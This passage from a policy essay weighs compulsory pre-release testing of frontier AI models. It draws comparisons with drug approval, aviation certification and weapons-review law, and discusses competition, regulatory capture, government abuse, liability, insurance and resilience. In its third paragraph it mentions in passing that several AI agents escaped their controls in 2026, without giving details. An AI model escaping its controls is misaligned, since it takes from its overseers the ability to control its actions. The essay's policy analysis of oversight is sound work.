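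Competition is a more general reason to expect too little testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software company could test its model for six more weeks but would lose $50 million in sales by doing so. The tests would have a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $20 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers.

- For the company, the tests are worth 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $20 million, so it skips them.
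- For everyone together, they are worth 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million, four times what they cost.

A careful chief executive might run the tests anyway, but would then have to explain to investors why customers had gone to a rival. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. Sofi reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic did not simply lower its standards, since the new policy added regular risk reports and outside review in high-risk cases. The Centre for the Governance of AI replied that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation.

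After several AI agents escaped their controls in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". On the whole, the premise that voluntary testing is not enough is well supported. The leading companies do test, some of them extensively, but nothing guarantees that they will continue or that new companies will do the same.

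### What approval costs in medicine and aviation

The burden of compulsory testing is harder to estimate, and both sides draw comparisons with older industries. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline in both the United States and Europe. On that timetable, GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, would have reached the public in 2026.

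Little of this time is spent waiting for officials. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within about a year, and charges a fee of more than $4 million. Most of the delay and expense comes from the trials. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main burden of gatekeeping in general is the experiments done before the decision.

Drug trials are slow because side effects take time to appear in human bodies. A tester can run a thousand copies of a model at once, so the schedule's full tests of the software company's model took weeks. But a drug stays the same after approval, while a developer may replace its model within months and need to repeat the tests. Drug companies also have patents, which give them years to earn back the cost of a delay.

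AI developers have much less time. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, says a frontier model earns its high margins in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts (quoted in Willison 2026). If that period lasts six months, the eight weeks in the earlier schedule would use up nearly a third of it. This calculation is right for a company that waits alone. If the law makes its rivals wait too, they also catch up later, and the company recovers much of the lost income. Customers, including those who would have used the model to repair their own software, would still get it two months late.

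Aviation shows that costly compulsory testing can still miss dangerous faults. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied, and left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Over the next two years, flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

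That history is evidence against relying on an applicant's own staff for approval. It also shows the value of being able to withdraw a product. The FAA could do so because it knew where every aircraft was, but an AI authority could do so only for models that run on their developers' servers.

Neither comparison supports a licensing process that takes years for AI models, and no one in this debate seems to want one. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue seems able to afford a compulsory test that lasts weeks, provided that the authority has enough staff to meet its deadlines. Amodei worries that AI will "jam or overload" drug regulators with new candidate drugs, and an AI regulator could be overloaded in the same way.

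### Whether approval would protect large companies

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects vetting to lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies control their regulator. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

The accusation has some merit because fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If a full set of tests cost $20 million, it would take about 3 per cent of the software company's annual revenue but only 0.1 per cent of a rival's $20 billion. Experts are also scarce and change employers. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report on California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives companies' risk reports.

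Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by applying frontier rules only to large developers. That spares start-ups, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It would be better for the state to pay for small companies' tests. The FDA does something similar when it waives the fee for a small company's first application.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because the regulator can watch them all, though they stress that this is unproven. If they are right, the concentration that critics fear would also make the rules easier to enforce, and a government would have to guard against becoming comfortable with that concentration.

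Anthropic's record doesn't fully fit the charge that it wants rules too strict for others. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government act on a third party's assessment, but the company's October draft bill would have required the government to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would have looked strict but rarely stopped anyone, and a large company may benefit more from such a law than from a strict one.

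### Whether officials would abuse the power

An official who can hold back a product can ask for something in return for approving it. Loesel describes how these requests might grow, from proof that a model will not help build cyber weapons to an explanation of why its answers conflict with federal policy. Loesel gives the example of China, where an algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after release, but regulators later withheld approval from models that did not match "core socialist values".

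The Center for American Progress, on the left, has similar fears about Washington's informal system. An administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the system offers little protection against them. According to the Cato Institute, the government justified its June action against Anthropic with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. Ball wrote that month, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that nobody knew the requirements for approval, apparently not even the administration.

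This is the most serious objection to licensing, but it applies even more strongly to having no statute. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball observes that the FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons Congress has listed. The agency must explain its reasons in writing, and the company can appeal, first within the agency and then in court. The Cato Institute still opposes an "FDA for AI" but concedes that a formal process guarantees due process and some predictability, and calls the informal one "somehow worse". The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to override the decision.

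Ball would go further and take the technical judgements away from politicians. Ball follows the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in separating democratic questions, such as how much catastrophic risk a country will tolerate, from technical ones, such as how serious a particular jailbreak is. Competing private bodies would answer the technical questions under public supervision. That should reduce political interference, but a body that competes for developers' business has a reason to be lenient, as Boeing's employees may have had. Randomly assigning testers to companies would weaken that incentive.

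No procedure fully protects a company from a hostile government. Londoño (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected speech. An administration that loses an argument about testing could still use export controls or procurement against the company. A testing law should therefore limit those powers too, for instance by barring officials from using them to punish a company whose model has passed.

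### Work abroad, in secret and by the state

RANE warned in June that restrictions on the release and export of American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. The warning is reasonable, but it concerns limits on who may have a model. A test that ends within weeks, after which the developer can sell to anyone, does far less damage. A developer also gains little by moving abroad if the duty applies to every model sold in a country, wherever the developer is based, as it does under the EU's rules. However, no national testing law can keep out models that people can download from anywhere.

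Secrecy is a harder problem. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company cannot easily hide a new product, because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must pay for it. An AI company that uses a model only for its own research has no customers who would notice it. Enforcing a testing duty on internal use requires inspectors, records of computing power and protection for employees who report violations. Without them, a strict rule on release might encourage companies to keep their strongest models for internal use.

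Governments tend to exempt themselves. The EU excludes military AI from its AI Act, and California leaves lawful federal activity out of its definition of catastrophic risk. But some of the gravest dangers come from states. Amodei imagines an automated drone army obeying unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse, and wants such weapons to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human commanders.

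Exempting states doesn't make it wrong to bind companies, any more than secret military aircraft make it wrong to certify airliners. But supporters of a civilian law should not present it as covering AI in general. The exemption could also be narrower. Secrecy doesn't justify skipping the tests, since testers with security clearance could run them.

### Liability, insurance, incident reports and resilience

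Carpenter and Ezell mention libertarian writers who would rely on self-regulation, duties of care and lawsuits after the event instead of approval, but reply that many industries already have these alongside approval, so a country does not have to choose between them.

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes. In the earlier example, a company that expected to pay for all $20 billion of damage would value the extra tests at $200 million and run them without any testing law. But a company can pay no more than it owns. If it had $4 billion in assets, the tests would be worth only $40 million to it, which is less than they cost. Victims would also have to prove which model an anonymous attacker had used. Liability therefore works best for ordinary harms with a known cause and worst for catastrophes.

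Compulsory insurance could fill part of that gap. An insurer covering the full $20 billion would want to see test results before it set a price, and would charge less for a well-tested model. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are hardly any for AI catastrophes. They might refuse to cover the worst cases, or charge a premium that is little better than a guess.

Incident reports would help supply the missing data. Arnold wants them to be compulsory, with a power to investigate serious cases, more visibility into internal use, and a government able to respond. Regulators of medicines have long collected reports of side effects, partly because no trial finds them all. Reporting is inexpensive, and testers can use the reports to decide what to look for next, but somebody has to be harmed or nearly harmed before there is anything to report.

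Resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most ambitious alternative. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a country cannot protect its power grid by testing its own companies' models, since an attacker can use somebody else's. The grid operator needs to repair its software, separate its control systems from the internet, and be able to restore power by hand.

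This is a strong argument against relying on testing alone, but it gives little reason to forgo testing, because testing and resilience work well together. A grid operator can learn from test results what attackers may soon be able to do, and a delay of several weeks gives the operator time to prepare. Resilience also has limits. Utilities can harden a grid over several years, but nobody knows how to make a population resilient to an engineered pandemic at similar cost.

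Kapoor and colleagues also warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They ask how drug trials could be faster, and the same question applies to an AI testing law. A test should lapse if it has not found a problem in years or if a cheaper one could replace it, unless the authority can justify keeping it.

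### What the record of weapons law implies

Article 36 has been binding for almost half a century, yet only about one in ten of the states it binds are known to review their weapons. Among the options, it is a duty to self-test, with no inspectors, penalties or requirement to publish. Other states may therefore not find out when a state breaks the law by never conducting a review.

The White House commitments were voluntary but had a similar weakness. In both cases, nobody was responsible for checking, and outsiders could not tell who had complied. The United States and Israel review their weapons even though they do not accept that Article 36 obliges them to. Making a duty formally binding therefore seems to matter less than whether those responsible have the staff to carry it out and expect someone to notice if they do not.

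Companies are easier to bind than states. A regulator can fine them, a court can order them to stop, and under licensing they cannot sell anything until they comply, so widespread neglect of a testing requirement is unlikely. The record of Article 36 is evidence against a law that only requires AI developers to test themselves, but it offers little evidence about independent testing with penalties, because weapons law has never included it.

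Some of the neglect may also be due to a lack of expertise, since many states buy a few ready-made weapons and have no lawyers or engineers who could review them. Penalties would not provide that expertise, but a shared testing service might. Small AI companies and universities would need one for the same reason.

Parliaments have more leverage over the major armed forces' use of AI than any outside inspector could realistically have, because they control the money. A legislature could refuse to fund the purchase of any AI targeting system until the ministry had certified that its legal review was complete and shown the review to a committee with security clearance. This would create a consequence for skipping the review, which Article 36 lacks, and would not need any other country's consent.
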